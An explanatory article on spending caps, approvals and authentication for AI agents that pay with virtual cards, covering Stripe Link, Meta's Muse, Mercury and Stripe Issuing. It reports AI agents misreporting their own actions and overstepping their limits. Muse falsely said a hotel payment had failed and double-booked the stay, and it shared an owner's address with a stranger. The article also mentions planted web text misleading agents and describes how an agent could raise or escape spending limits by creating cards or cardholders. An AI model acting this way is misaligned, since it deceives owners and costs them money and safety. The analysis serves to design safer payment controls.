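# Spending caps on virtual cards for AI agents, and the authentication steps that still need a person

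## How a card payment is limited, approved and authenticated

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks for a user. Some tasks involve spending money, such as ordering supplies or booking a flight. Online shops generally take cards, so a simple way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number. Several companies now offer virtual cards for this purpose. A virtual card has a number, an expiry date and a security code, but no physical card. It usually has a spending cap, which is the most that merchants may charge to it. The issuer (the bank or company that provides the card and accepts or declines each charge) enforces the cap. The cap limits how much the owner can lose, but it does not establish who is paying or who is travelling, and a payment or booking often still needs a person at those steps.

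Someone might ask an agent to book a flight and hotel for a weekend away for under 600 dollars. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), an article on payments regulation by the law firm Freshfields, gives a similar example in which an agent searches for a holiday in Argentina below a set price, watches prices, handles the checkout and pays. If the agent holds the owner's ordinary credit card, the 600-dollar limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the bank doesn't know about it. The agent might mistake a per-person fare for the total, buy two tickets by resubmitting the form when the page hangs, or book the wrong month on a non-refundable fare. Someone might also plant text on a web page to mislead the agent, and Freshfields lists such deceptive prompts among the new ways to attack agents. The card number also passes through the agent's software and at least one merchant's, and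 either could leak it. The owner may later recover some of the money through a refund or a dispute, but until then only the credit limit caps the loss, or the bank balance if the card is a debit card.

### From the checkout form to the merchant's money

Suppose the agent finds a flight for 380 dollars. It enters the card number, expiry date, security code and billing address into the airline's form and submits it. The airline (the merchant) sends these details through its own bank or payment company to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network forwards a request to the issuer, which approves or declines the 380-dollar charge, a decision called the authorisation.

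Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, a guide for businesses that issue cards through the payments company Stripe, describes the order of the checks. Stripe first checks whether the balance behind the card is large enough, whether the card is active and whether the spending controls, including the cap, allow the charge. If any check fails, Stripe declines the charge at once. If they all pass, the business that ordered the card can also decide whether to approve the charge. Stripe sends the request to the business's server and applies a preset rule if it gets no answer within two seconds. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* suggests using that time to compare the merchant's name with the agent's task and the amount with the expected price. The decision then goes back through the network, and the agent sees either a confirmation or a decline.

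After approval, Stripe holds the 380 dollars until the airline claims the money, cancels the request or lets it lapse. The airline is paid only when it claims the money, a step called capture. Capture normally follows within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, but airlines, hotels and car rental companies have up to 31 days. Stripe does not apply the cap again at capture, which is one reason a final charge can exceed the limit.

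A merchant can also ask to increase a hold after it has been approved. In Stripe's example, a hotel places a hold of 100 dollars and later requests another 20 for room service. The issuer treats the 20 dollars as a new request and may decline it, but the original 100 stays approved either way. On the weekend trip, a card whose limit covers only the flight and the hotel's first hold can therefore be declined when the guest orders dinner.

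### Prepaid, capped and one-time cards

People use these three terms almost interchangeably for a card that limits losses, but one describes where the money is held, another how much of it a merchant can charge, and the third how many times the card number works.

A prepaid card holds money the owner loaded in advance. CFPB's *How are prepaid cards, debit cards, and credit cards different?*, a guide from the US consumer finance regulator, explains that such a card isn't linked to a bank account and that an attempt to spend more than the balance generally fails. If the owner loads 600 dollars onto a card without overdraft, the agent can't spend more than that. Some prepaid cards let the holder overdraw for a fee, so an owner who wants a hard limit should check for this. The owner also has to load the money beforehand, whether or not the agent ever finds a trip.

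A capped card on a larger account relies on the issuer to enforce the limit. Privacy, a US company that sells virtual cards to consumers, has customers connect a bank account or debit card and then set a limit on each card. Privacy declines any charge that exceeds the limit and notifies the customer, according to its *Spend Limits for Virtual Cards*. If the account holds 20,000 dollars and the card is capped at 600, the issuer keeps the agent from spending the other 19,400 by enforcing that cap. The owner has the convenience of changing the limit at any time, but an agent with access to the owner's card settings could also raise it.

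The period of the cap matters as much as the amount. Privacy's price list, *A Plan for Everyone*, offers limits per transaction, per month, per year or in total. A limit of 600 dollars per transaction would let the agent buy the 380-dollar flight repeatedly, because each purchase is checked separately. A monthly limit would block a second ticket that month but allow another the next. The owner of the weekend trip needs a limit of 600 dollars in total. Issuers can also restrict where the money is spent. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lets a business restrict a card by country or by merchant category, a code for the type of business charging the card. Stripe's example for a travel-booking agent is a card that works only at airlines and hotels. Such a card would block a purchase of headphones from an electronics shop but could still be used to book a flight to the wrong city.

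A one-time card stops working after one purchase. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes virtual cards that Stripe can cancel after a set number of payments, including just one, and Privacy's single-use cards close after the first transaction. A one-time card still needs a spending cap, because the single purchase could be of any size. Its main benefit is that a thief who later copies the number from a merchant's records can't use it. It also suits purchases that a person reviews one at a time. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a service that gives an agent a one-time card only after the agent's owner has approved the request.

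Paying an airline and a hotel that charge separately takes two one-time cards, and the owner (or the agent) has to decide in advance how to divide the 600 dollars between them. Tight caps can also make payments fail. Spendesk, which provides cards to companies, warns on its help pages that this can happen even when the budget equals the price, because some merchants run a small test charge in addition to the real one. It advises asking for a new card with a slightly higher budget.

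One card can be prepaid, capped and one-time. For example, an owner could load a balance and then create a single-use number that draws on it, with a 400-dollar cap.

### Where the issuer may ask for the cardholder

Payer authentication checks that the person entitled to use the card agrees to the payment, which the earlier checks on the card and the money do not establish. The usual procedure for online card payments is 3-D Secure. Visa developed the first version in 2001, and EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published its successor in 2016.

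EMVCo's *EMV® 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022) describes how EMV 3DS works. The merchant sends the issuer data about the transaction, the payment method and the device. The issuer uses this data to assess the payment's risk and decide what authentication it needs. For a higher-risk payment, the issuer can ask the buyer to prove they are the cardholder with a one-time passcode, answers to questions or a biometric such as a fingerprint. If the payment looks ordinary, the buyer may not notice the check.

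Authentication happens before authorisation. If a challenge fails, the process ends without authorisation, according to Stripe's *Issuer-app authentication*. So the agent buying a 380-dollar flight with a 600-dollar cap can still be stopped at checkout because it needs the code on its owner's phone. If the owner is asleep, the checkout may time out and the fare may change. Even if the owner approves the payment on the phone, the issuer may still decline it, for example because the amount is over the cap.

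It is hard to predict whether a challenge will appear, because that depends on several parties. According to Stripe's *Cardholder authentication using 3D Secure*, the merchant starts the procedure, and has good reason to, because liability for fraud then moves from the merchant to the issuer in most cases. The cardholder sees a challenge only if the card is enrolled in 3D Secure. Cards that businesses issue through Stripe in the United States are enrolled only if the business asks, while those in the UK and the EU are enrolled by default, because the law there requires payer authentication for many electronic payments. An agent could therefore complete one airline's checkout without a challenge and be stopped by one at another airline's checkout, using the same card.

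Agents may well face more authentication challenges than people do, though this is an inference and hasn't been measured. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems flag payment requests made in quick succession because they usually indicate a compromised account, but an agent can make such requests within seconds for legitimate reasons. Retrying is a poor strategy because Stripe disables 3-D Secure for the cardholder's cards for an hour after three failed attempts in a short period.

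### Allowance, consent, identity and admission

Most failures look the same to the agent, which sees only that the booking did not go through. Whether a payment succeeds depends on four separate questions, which different parties answer.

The issuer checks the balance and the cap to decide whether the card has enough allowance for a payment. If the only remaining flight and hotel cost 640 dollars together, a card capped at 600 dollars cannot pay for both, and the owner can either raise the limit or not take the trip.

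Authentication checks whether the rightful payer consents to a charge. A spending cap is not enough for this, even though an owner who sets one has in a sense consented beforehand to anything below it. When the issuer sees a charge of 380 dollars on a valid card, within the cap, it can't tell from that alone whether the charge came from the owner's agent or from a thief who copied the number. A passcode sent to the owner's phone is one way to tell them apart.

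Checking the identity of a traveller or guest is separate from proving that the cardholder consents to pay. A mother can buy a plane ticket for her daughter with her own card and approve the charge with her fingerprint. That satisfies the issuer, but the airline still needs the daughter's name on the ticket and, on an international flight, her passport.

A merchant's website can turn software away before any payment request exists, for instance with a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Freshfields reports that some payment platforms admit only registered AI agents, while others analyse a visiting agent's behaviour to work out its purpose. On a platform that requires registration, an unregistered agent is refused even if its card has 600 dollars available and its owner is ready to approve the payment.

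Confusing a card's spending limit with approval or authentication leads to the wrong remedy. Stripe records separate reasons for a decline, including insufficient funds, a breach of the spending controls and failed verification. Raising the cap fixes only the second. An owner who raises the limit after every failed booking takes on more risk, and the booking may still fail.

### What an agent can type and what it cannot

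A checkout form asks for details such as a name, date of birth, passport number, billing address and the three-digit security code on a card. An agent can type any of these once its owner has supplied them. Issuers check some of them, and Stripe reports for each charge whether the address, postal code and security code match the issuer's records. A match is evidence that whoever filled in the form had the information, but it is weaker evidence of who filled it in.

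Other steps need something the owner has not given the agent, and in some cases cannot. A fingerprint or face scan needs the owner's body, an approval in a banking app needs their phone, and a passport check at a desk needs them to be there in person. Freshfields says the usual methods for payments assume a human who enters a PIN, provides a biometric or responds to a notification, and that an agent cannot do these things "in the conventional sense".

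A one-time passcode is meant to prove that the cardholder has a particular phone or inbox at hand, but an agent that can read the code can also enter it. In the United States, Stripe may send the code by email when it has no phone number for the cardholder. An agent with access to that inbox could pass the check, and Stripe would record the shopper as successfully verified even though the cardholder had seen nothing. In the UK and the EU, the cardholder should also see a list of payments and pick out the ones they recognise. An agent that made those payments could presumably do this too.

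Authentication is therefore sometimes technically easier for an agent to complete than it looks, but rules can still prohibit it. When a business runs the challenge in its own app, Stripe requires the cardholder to authenticate directly and forbids approvals on their behalf. An owner who lets the agent read the codes avoids a few interruptions but loses the only step in the payment at which the issuer would have asked a person to confirm the purchase.

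## One-time cards approved purchase by purchase: Stripe Link and Meta's Muse

Link is Stripe's digital wallet, where shoppers save cards and bank accounts for faster checkout. In 2026 Stripe opened it to AI agents. Link never shows the agent the saved cards. To buy something, the agent requests the money from Link, and the owner approves or refuses. If the owner approves, Link gives the agent a one-time card capped at the approved amount, so the owner sets a spending cap for each purchase instead of choosing one in advance. Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, pays this way.

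### From a request to a card number

The owner first gives the agent access to their Link account. Each purchase then begins with a spend request for a particular amount at a particular seller. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, uses the example of a $35 book, *Working in Public*, from Stripe Press.

The agent looks at the checkout page first, because the way the shop takes payment determines what the agent asks for. Some checkouts built on Stripe accept a token, a code that stands in for the card, and use it to complete the whole payment step, including the addresses. Some sellers accept another kind of token directly from software. The default request is for a card number, which the agent types in when the shop has only an ordinary card form.

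The agent then sends Link the amount, the seller's name and web address, and an explanation of what it is buying and why. The explanation must be at least 100 characters long, and the owner reads it when deciding whether to approve the purchase. The agent can optionally add a list of items and a breakdown of the total.

The owner has 30 minutes to approve or decline, on Link's website or in its app. Meanwhile the agent keeps checking the request, every two seconds in Stripe's example. The checking command stops after ten minutes unless the developer sets a longer time, so if the owner takes twenty minutes to approve a book, the agent may already have stopped trying to buy it.

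If the owner declines or the 30 minutes run out, the agent needs a new request to try again. If the owner approves, the agent collects the card details and enters them in the shop's form. In Stripe's example, the card expires 12 hours after the agent made the request.

The owner decides whether to approve a purchase based mostly on the agent's own description of it. For a card number, Link takes the seller's name from the agent, though for both kinds of token it identifies the seller itself. If planted text leads an agent to a fake bookshop that it mistakes for a real one, the approval screen could therefore show the real shop's name.

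### When 35 dollars becomes 75

An agent often has to request approval before the final price is available. Some checkouts show shipping or tax only after the buyer has entered card details, and the agent has no card to enter until the purchase is approved.

Stripe lets the agent raise the amount if the owner approves again. In the guide's example, the total goes from 35 dollars to 75, so the agent changes the request to 75 dollars, not the extra 40. Once the owner approves, Link increases the sum set aside so that the same card covers the new total. This works only if the card hasn't yet paid for anything, and Stripe doesn't guarantee it even then. If the increase fails, the request remains usable for 35 dollars, and the agent can cancel it and start a new one at the higher price. If the shop tries to charge 75 dollars without a second approval, the agent also has to request the correct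 amount.

If a 35-dollar book now costs 75, the agent needs a second approval, and the owner would probably want to know about the increase. With a 100-dollar cap set in advance, the agent could have paid without telling the owner. But an unexpected two dollars of sales tax also requires a second approval. The agent could avoid this by asking for 40 dollars at the start, though the owner would then be approving a little extra money for no specific purpose.

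### Where the owner has to step in

Approving a purchase in Link doesn't guarantee that it can go ahead. The issuer may want its own proof that the cardholder agrees, or Link may need to know more about its customer. Stripe then marks the request as needing action and tells the agent what to pass on to the owner. The main cases are these:

| What has happened | What the owner does | What becomes of the request |
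| --- | --- | --- |
| The issuer wants a 3-D Secure challenge | Completes it on a page Stripe provides | It resumes by itself |
| The owner didn't complete the challenge | Approves a new request | The old one expires |
| The saved card was declined | Picks another card and approves a new request | The old one expires |
| The shop's charge exceeded the approved amount | Approves a new request for the right amount | The old one expires |
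| Link needs to verify the owner's identity | Completes the check, then approves a new request | The old one expires |

Only the 3-D Secure challenge leaves the original request open. The owner might approve the 35-dollar book in Link and then have to enter a code from the bank before the agent gets its card. The first approval goes to Stripe, and the bank has only Stripe's report of it until the cardholder answers the challenge.

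Identity verification applies to the Link account rather than the purchase, so it identifies the account's owner, who may not be the person travelling. According to Samler's *What to know about Link*, new users must verify their identity with a Social Security number or driver's licence when they sign up. Stripe's guide includes a check that uses the owner's US Social Security number and another for customers who need further verification. An agent can look up whether a check is outstanding before it makes a request, so that the owner isn't asked to approve a purchase that can't go through.

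The shop's website can also block the agent. Stripe invites agents to report these failures so that it can find checkouts that need improving.

### Limits per purchase, per day and per thirty days

Link can also limit how much a customer's agents spend in one purchase, in a day and over thirty days, though any of these amounts can be unlimited. An agent can look up each limit, how much of it the customer has used and how much remains. Stripe recommends checking this before requesting a purchase, since a request above the limit would waste the customer's approval.

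Suppose the limits are a hypothetical $500 per purchase, $800 per day and $2,000 over thirty days, and the owner's agents have already spent $1,700 this month. A $380 flight is below the first two limits but above the $300 left under the third, so the owner can't buy it through the agent even if they approve the purchase.

These limits matter most when the owner isn't reading the requests carefully. None of them would stop a single wrong order for $35, but the per-purchase limit restricts the damage from one bad approval. The daily limit would interrupt an agent that keeps reordering the same thing, and the thirty-day limit would eventually stop a long run of small purchases that each looked reasonable.

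### Keeping the card number out of the transcript

A language model works from a transcript that contains its instructions, the pages it has read and the output of the commands it has run. If a command prints a card number, the number enters the transcript, which the company running the agent may store and logging software may copy elsewhere. Text planted on a web page might also cause the model to reveal the number to someone, though Stripe's warning is about storage.

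For this reason Stripe leaves the card details out by default when an agent looks up a request. It advises companies that host agents to write the details straight to a file with restricted access. The command then outputs only the card's brand, last four digits, expiry date and the file's location. Ordinary software can fill in the checkout form from that file.

A leaked one-time card number can be used for at most one purchase, but it works from the moment of approval until the agent uses it. If the agent stalls while booking a $600 trip, someone who has the number could spend the money first.

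### How Muse pays

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and announced it in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Each user's agent has its own cloud computer, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app.

Link issues a single-use virtual card for an approved purchase only when the business doesn't accept Link. More than a million businesses do accept it, and there Muse can check out with any payment method the owner has saved, as Stripe announced on the day of the launch. In both cases, the owner approves the total in the chat with Muse, and Muse doesn't see the underlying payment details.

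Owners can loosen Muse's approval rules for most tasks, for example by letting it act without asking each time, but they must approve every purchase, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). A separate security agent checks Muse's actions against the permissions the owner has granted. That should help against unauthorised purchases, but because the agent is checking permission, an order for the wrong dates could still pass.

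Meta also says that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in an owner's connected email. So if the bank emails a passcode for a challenge, the owner has to open the message.

Some owners will prefer to make the payment themselves. In Mint's *I tried Meta's Muse AI agent*, a tester asked Muse to find a rain poncho for her child's bike seat. Muse found one, loaded the checkout page and asked her to connect Link. Instead, she took control of the browser and typed in her own card number. The shop therefore received her real number, and no purchase-specific cap applied.

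Approving a purchase can be easier than the other steps it requires. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes three basic errands that Muse had trouble with. The testers had to share credentials and connect apps one by one, and a checkout still didn't go through.

Muse reached the UK on 24 November 2026, but how it pays there is less clear. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026), Muse can check out with Link using a "unique, digital version of your card" that only agents using Link can access. Meta doesn't call this card single-use. Muse can also pay through Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, at stores that support it, and Meta says PayPal is coming soon.

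In October, Stripe's developer guide limited agent payments to customers in the United States and Canada, although sellers could be elsewhere. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026), a Brazilian report from 19 October, described the wallet as available only in the United States, with international expansion planned. Stripe probably extended the service in time for Muse's UK launch, but it is unclear whether British customers get the same one-time numbers, limits and identity checks, apart from the Social Security check, which can't carry over.

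Before launching Muse in the UK, Meta committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. Meta also held talks before the launch with the Competition and Markets Authority, which said they had led to changes meant to make the app's terms fairer.

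### The 414-dollar hotel booking

Shortly after the US launch, a journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. The Information published the story as *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary that software wrote and published without human review, so they deserve some caution.

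The journalist supplied payment details through a process that involved Stripe and the bank Chase. Muse then reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the charge had gone through. When the journalist showed Muse a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a Marriott confirmation number, but Muse had made two bookings for the same stay. Hotel staff cancelled one, which saved the journalist a further $408 plus taxes and fees (the headline's figure is $414).

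A per-purchase cap would have allowed both bookings, since each was the expected price of a two-night stay. A total cap of 450 dollars could have blocked a second charge, but the hotel might still have held two rooms in the journalist's name and expected payment later.

Le Fil IA doesn't say whether the journalist approved one payment or two, but approval might not have caught the mistake in either case. If Muse requested approval again after reporting a failure, even a careful person had good reason to say yes, because the hotel, dates and price would all have been right. Only Muse's report that the first attempt had failed would have been wrong. If Muse instead submitted the hotel's form twice after one approval, the journalist had no chance to reject the second payment.

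The owner needed information that didn't pass through Muse, and in this case a screenshot of the charge exposed the false report. Link keeps its own record of each request, which shows whether the payment is in progress, has succeeded or has failed. Stripe tells developers to have the agent read the reason for a failure before it retries. Developers can also attach a unique key to a purchase, so that if the agent sends the same spend request again, Link returns the original instead of creating another. Either precaution could prevent some double payments, but an agent could still fill in a hotel's booking form twice, because Link has no access to the hotel's reservations.

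### Is it worth approving every purchase?

A spending cap doesn't catch a wrong purchase that costs the same as the right one. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) gives the example of shoes in the wrong size at a plausible total. A person who knows their size can quickly spot the mistake. The same goes for a trip booked in the wrong month.

The owner can only catch mistakes that are visible on the approval screen. In an example from Stripe's guide, the agent lists one pair of running shoes at 120 dollars, with the description "Trail runners", plus 11 dollars for shipping. It doesn't give a size, so the owner can't tell whether the shoes would fit. This is easy to fix because the description field has room for the size, but the agent or its developer has to know which details matter. For a flight, a useful screen would show the dates, airports, passenger's name and refund terms,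 ideally taken from the airline's page rather than the agent's summary.

Approving every purchase also takes time and can defeat the purpose of having an agent. Meta advertises Muse as able to keep working while its owner is away, but if Muse requests approval at three in the morning, Link's 30-minute window will probably close before the owner wakes up.

Attention may be the harder problem. People will probably read a request that comes once a week, but someone who gets ten a day, nearly all of them correct, has every reason to start approving them without reading, including the rare bad one. This is usually called approval fatigue. Exame reported, citing figures from Stripe, that the number of agent purchases through Link grew 38-fold in a month. Stripe gave no absolute numbers, so the starting point may have been tiny. Judging whether owners were really reviewing requests would also require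 data on how many they refused or how long they looked at them, which the growth figure doesn't include.

Some software also lets people turn off approval requests. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, gave Muse an "always allow" permission for his Facebook Marketplace account, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's address and wrongly told the buyer that he was at home. The buyer, a stranger, turned up at his door that night. Robb had thought Muse would ask him before accepting offers or sharing personal details. In another negotiation, Muse proposed a price 100 dollars below his minimum, an error that Meta acknowledged.

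This anecdote about selling shows that an owner can grant a standing permission without understanding what it covers, but a single case can't show how often people choose such permissions. Meta's refusal to offer the same option for purchases therefore looks sensible, although people can still approve a purchase without reading the screen.

Consumer surveys suggest that many people would want to be asked before an agent buys something. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reports a *Vogue Business* survey in which 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an agent that understood their taste and purchase history, and 72% said they would not share card details. More than half had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty, so many were judging something unfamiliar. In Brazil, 41% of people surveyed by the payments company Global Payments required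 confirmation before a purchase by AI, according to Exame.

Only 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments for them, according to a Visa survey cited by Wirex (2026). Wirex gives no sample size and cited the figure while launching its own payment agent. Some of the distrust is specific to Meta. Gadget Flow's *First impressions* cites an Oppenheimer survey in which 8% of Americans said they would trust Meta with their passwords, compared with 30% for Google.

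These answers mix several worries. A one-time card deals fairly well with the fear of handing over card details, because the agent never gets the real number, but it does much less for someone who doubts that the agent will buy the right thing. People also don't always act on what they tell surveys. Muse had more than 3.4 million downloads by the time of Mint's test, though downloading an agent doesn't mean letting it spend money.

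Requiring approval makes much more sense for expensive purchases than for cheap ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets one order in fifty wrong, the owner notices half of the mistakes, and a mistake wastes the whole price. Reviewing an order then saves 1% of its price on average, which is about 4 dollars on a 408-dollar hotel stay and 8 cents on an 8-dollar pack of whiteboard markers. Most people would spend half a minute to save 4 dollars, but few would do it for 8 cents. If a stream of small requests teaches them to stop reading, they will also miss more mistakes in expensive orders.

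Link doesn't currently make this distinction. Claude Duet, an Anthropic app for small businesses, also pays with Link's virtual cards. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* mentions whiteboard markers among the things it might buy, and the business owner has to approve those too. Wirex's agent, Navoka, which launched by invitation in November 2026, pays by itself within limits that the user sets and the agent can't change. It asks the user only about payments outside those limits. Stripe has said it plans to let Link customers set spending limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval, but its website still listed this as a future feature in October.

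## Company cards with a standing budget: Stripe Issuing and Mercury

When an agent makes dozens of small purchases a week for a company, approving each one is impractical. The company can instead give the agent a card with a standing budget, which lets it buy repeatedly without asking, up to a cap.

Nobody reviews a purchase before the agent makes it, so the company relies heavily on the cap. How much the company can lose also depends on when the limit resets, how many cards the agent has, and what merchants do after the issuer approves a charge. An agent with one card limited to 1,000 dollars a month can spend 2,000 dollars within minutes if it uses the full limit just before the month ends and again just after.

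### Mercury's agent cards

Mercury is a US company that provides business accounts through partner banks. On 11 August, it introduced dedicated cards for agents as part of a wider system for company budgets and expenses (Mercury, 2026). Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, told Fast Company that customers had already been giving agents Mercury's ordinary virtual cards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*.

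An agent card is a debit or credit card that works at any online shop that takes Mastercard. An employee with permission to manage cards creates it in Mercury's app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. To buy something, the agent fetches the card number, expiry date and security code from Mercury and enters them at checkout. PYMNTS reports that the company can also choose which merchants and categories the card works for, and that Mercury declines purchases outside those rules.

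According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, only a person can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it. Software connected to Mercury can create ordinary virtual cards, but it can't read their numbers, so it can't spend with them. It can read card numbers only for agent cards that a person has given it.

Mercury says these rules cap a company's exposure at the limits on its agent cards. That holds only for what the agent itself can do, because merchants can sometimes charge more than a limit allows. The rules govern requests that software sends to Mercury directly, so an agent that controls a web browser could presumably raise its own limit if an employee had left that browser logged in to Mercury.

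An employee can ask for an exception, as PYMNTS points out, but an agent's card declines the charge. If a hotel room costs $10 more than the agent has left for the week, the agent has to wait until a person raises the limit or the week ends.

Mercury holds the company responsible for what its agent buys, as it would for an employee's purchases. Once the agent has fetched the card number, the company and its AI provider also have to protect it. A leak does more damage than with a one-time card, because a thief can keep using the number until the budget runs out or someone freezes the card.

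Some competitors set different limits. Ramp creates a new card number for each purchase and blocks 13 merchant categories, including pharmacies, betting and securities brokers. According to Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*, its agent cards don't support recurring charges, such as monthly software subscriptions. They also don't support 3-D Secure, so they will fail at many shops in the UK and the EU. Corpay lets agents create cards themselves, including for payments that no person initiates, The Paypers reports. Sunrate also lets agents create cards. It can restrict a card by currency and period of validity, and its software refers riskier payments to a person, according to The Paypers.

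### Limits and live approval on Stripe Issuing

Stripe Issuing lets businesses create their own cards and write the rules for them. A company could give a travel-booking agent a card that works only at airlines and hotels, with limits of 100 dollars per authorisation and 1,000 dollars per month. Stripe uses these settings in its developer examples.

The agent can book a 90-dollar hotel room but can't pay a 90-dollar restaurant bill, because the card doesn't allow that merchant category. It also can't buy the 380-dollar flight from the weekend trip, even if it has spent nothing all month, because the fare exceeds the 100-dollar limit per authorisation. The company could raise that limit to 400 dollars, but a mistaken hotel charge could then be four times as large. It would be safer to keep the 100-dollar limit for routine bookings and issue a separate one-time card for the flight.

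The list of permitted categories matters because a spending limit on one category doesn't block purchases in others. If the company set a monthly limit for hotels but forgot to restrict the card to hotels, the agent could still buy electronics. That purchase wouldn't count towards the hotel limit, and the main remaining barrier would be Stripe's default limit of $10,000 per authorisation, which applies to every card.

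The company's own server can then approve or decline, in real time, each charge that passes these controls. Stripe sends the server the amount, the merchant's name, category and location, and any notes the company attached to the card, such as the agent's task or the one merchant it should be paying. The server can also count the agent's recent purchase attempts.

The default two-second timeout is too short for a person to read the request, so the company has to write its rules in advance. It also has to choose whether Stripe approves or declines a charge when the company's server doesn't answer in time, according to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*. If Stripe approves these charges, the company loses its extra checks whenever its server fails, although the card's limits still apply. Declining them will make some legitimate bookings fail, but it seems the better default for an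 agent that works unattended.

Even live approval does little to prevent a hotel booking for the wrong month, because the request in Stripe's example doesn't include the dates of stay.

### How a card can exceed its limit

The calculations below use the card with limits of 100 dollars per authorisation and 1,000 dollars per month. They exclude Stripe's default account-wide limits, which the company can ask Stripe to lift.

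Stripe doesn't apply its limits again at capture, so how far a charge can exceed the authorised amount depends mainly on the card network's rules. Visa allows hotels outside the European Economic Area to capture up to 15% more than the authorised amount, according to Stripe's *Capture more than the authorized amount on a payment*. A hotel could therefore charge 115 dollars on a 100-dollar authorisation.

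If the agent makes ten bookings at 100 dollars on a card with a monthly limit of 1,000 dollars, and the hotels then capture 115 dollars for each, the month's total is 1,150 dollars. The excess is smaller when the captures arrive between bookings, because Stripe counts both captures and outstanding authorisations towards the limit. After eight captures at 115 dollars, the card has 80 dollars left. A ninth booking at 80 dollars, captured at 92, would bring the total to 1,012 dollars. However, hotels can capture weeks later, so all ten authorisations could easily come before the first capture.

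The 15% ceiling is a network rule for merchants, who might break it. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant gets authorisation for $75 and takes $92, an increase of 23%. Stripe advises disputing the extra $17 afterwards.

Merchants can sometimes make a **forced charge**, which takes money without authorisation or even after a decline. Lithic, another card-issuing provider, warns in *Spend Limits* that its limits can't block these charges. Some are legitimate. In developer notes for HCB, a platform whose cards run on Stripe, sampoder gives the example of food bought on a plane with no internet connection, where the terminal can't ask the issuer for approval.

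If the agent has already spent its 1,000 dollars and a hotel forces through a charge of 250 dollars, the total becomes 1,250 dollars. The excess could be larger, since neither limit applies to a forced charge.

Stripe's daily, weekly and monthly limits reset at midnight UTC. With a daily limit of 500 dollars, an agent could spend 500 at 23:58 and another 500 at 00:01, or 1,000 dollars in three minutes. Midnight UTC is 4 p.m. in San Francisco in winter, when an agent may well be busy. A monthly limit of 1,000 dollars would allow 2,000 dollars with the same timing at the end of a month. Stripe's guide for agents describes these periods as rolling, but its page on spending controls specifies the midnight start.

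A rolling limit prevents this burst. Lithic's daily limits look back 24 hours from each purchase request, so the agent that spent 500 dollars at 23:58 would have to wait until the following night to spend more. But Lithic's monthly limit looks back only about 25 days. An agent with a monthly limit of 1,000 dollars could spend it all on the 1st and again around the 26th. At that rate, it would spend about 14,600 dollars a year, while the company may have expected 12,000.

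Rolling limits can also be stricter than the company intended. In Lithic's example, a card with a monthly limit of $1,000 is charged $900 on the first day and refunded in full on the fifth. Lithic still declines a $900 purchase on the tenth, because refunds don't restore a monthly limit. An agent that cancels a refundable flight to book a better one could have the new booking declined for this reason.

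**Delayed totals.** Stripe can take up to 30 seconds to add a charge to the running total. Suppose each charge takes the full 30 seconds and the agent, or several agents sharing the card, makes a 100-dollar purchase every two seconds. The tenth purchase, at 18 seconds, uses up the monthly limit, but Stripe doesn't count it until 48 seconds. By then another 14 purchases could have gone through, for a total of 2,400 dollars. This is a worst case that a person shopping by hand would hardly ever cause, but software can, especially if it retries in a loop.

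Raising a card's limit can also reset the count of what has been spent. In an American Express example, a virtual card has a monthly limit of $500, and the holder has spent $400. If the company raises the limit to $1,000, the holder can spend another $1,000 that month, for a total of $1,400. To keep the month's total to $1,000, an employee would need to set the new limit at $600.

### When the agent can create cards

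A card's limit applies only to that card. If an agent can create 25 cards with a monthly limit of $1,000 each, it can spend $25,000 a month without exceeding any card's limit. Even an agent that is only trying to finish a booking may respond to a declined card by creating another.

Stripe lets a business connect an agent that can create cards and cardholders, the people named on the cards. Privacy, the consumer card company, has a connector that lets Anthropic's Claude create a card, read its number, change its spending limit and reactivate it after a pause, according to Anthropic's *Privacy.com*. An agent with permission to use all of these functions could undo any limit its owner had placed on a card. Mercury avoids this problem by never letting the agent both create a card and read its number.

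An agent must not be able to bypass a limit set above card level. Stripe offers a limit per cardholder, which covers all of that person's cards. A cardholder limit of 3,000 dollars a month would hold the 25 cards to that total instead of 25,000 dollars. But an agent that can create cardholders could get around the limit by adding a new one, so the company should either withhold that permission or cap the whole account. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains how to set permissions when connecting an agent.

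Stripe's standard programme has default ceilings that a business can change only by contacting Stripe. They allow 25 new cards a week, 500 dollars per card per day and 5,000 dollars a week across the account, according to Stripe's *Issuing for your business*. Over four weeks, an agent could create 100 cards with monthly limits of 1,000 dollars each, or 100,000 dollars combined, but the account could spend only 20,000. That is still 20 times the budget of a company that planned for one such card. Stripe's custom programme has no such ceilings, so a company that uses it should have its server add up spending across all cards before approving a charge.

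Meow, which provides business accounts with tools for AI agents, describes another arrangement in *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026). A company can either turn card creation off or leave it on with a daily limit for each agent that covers all its cards. Meow's example limit of $10,000 a day would still allow $300,000 over 30 days. An agent that can keep creating cards therefore needs a monthly limit as well as a daily one.

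### What a prepaid balance changes

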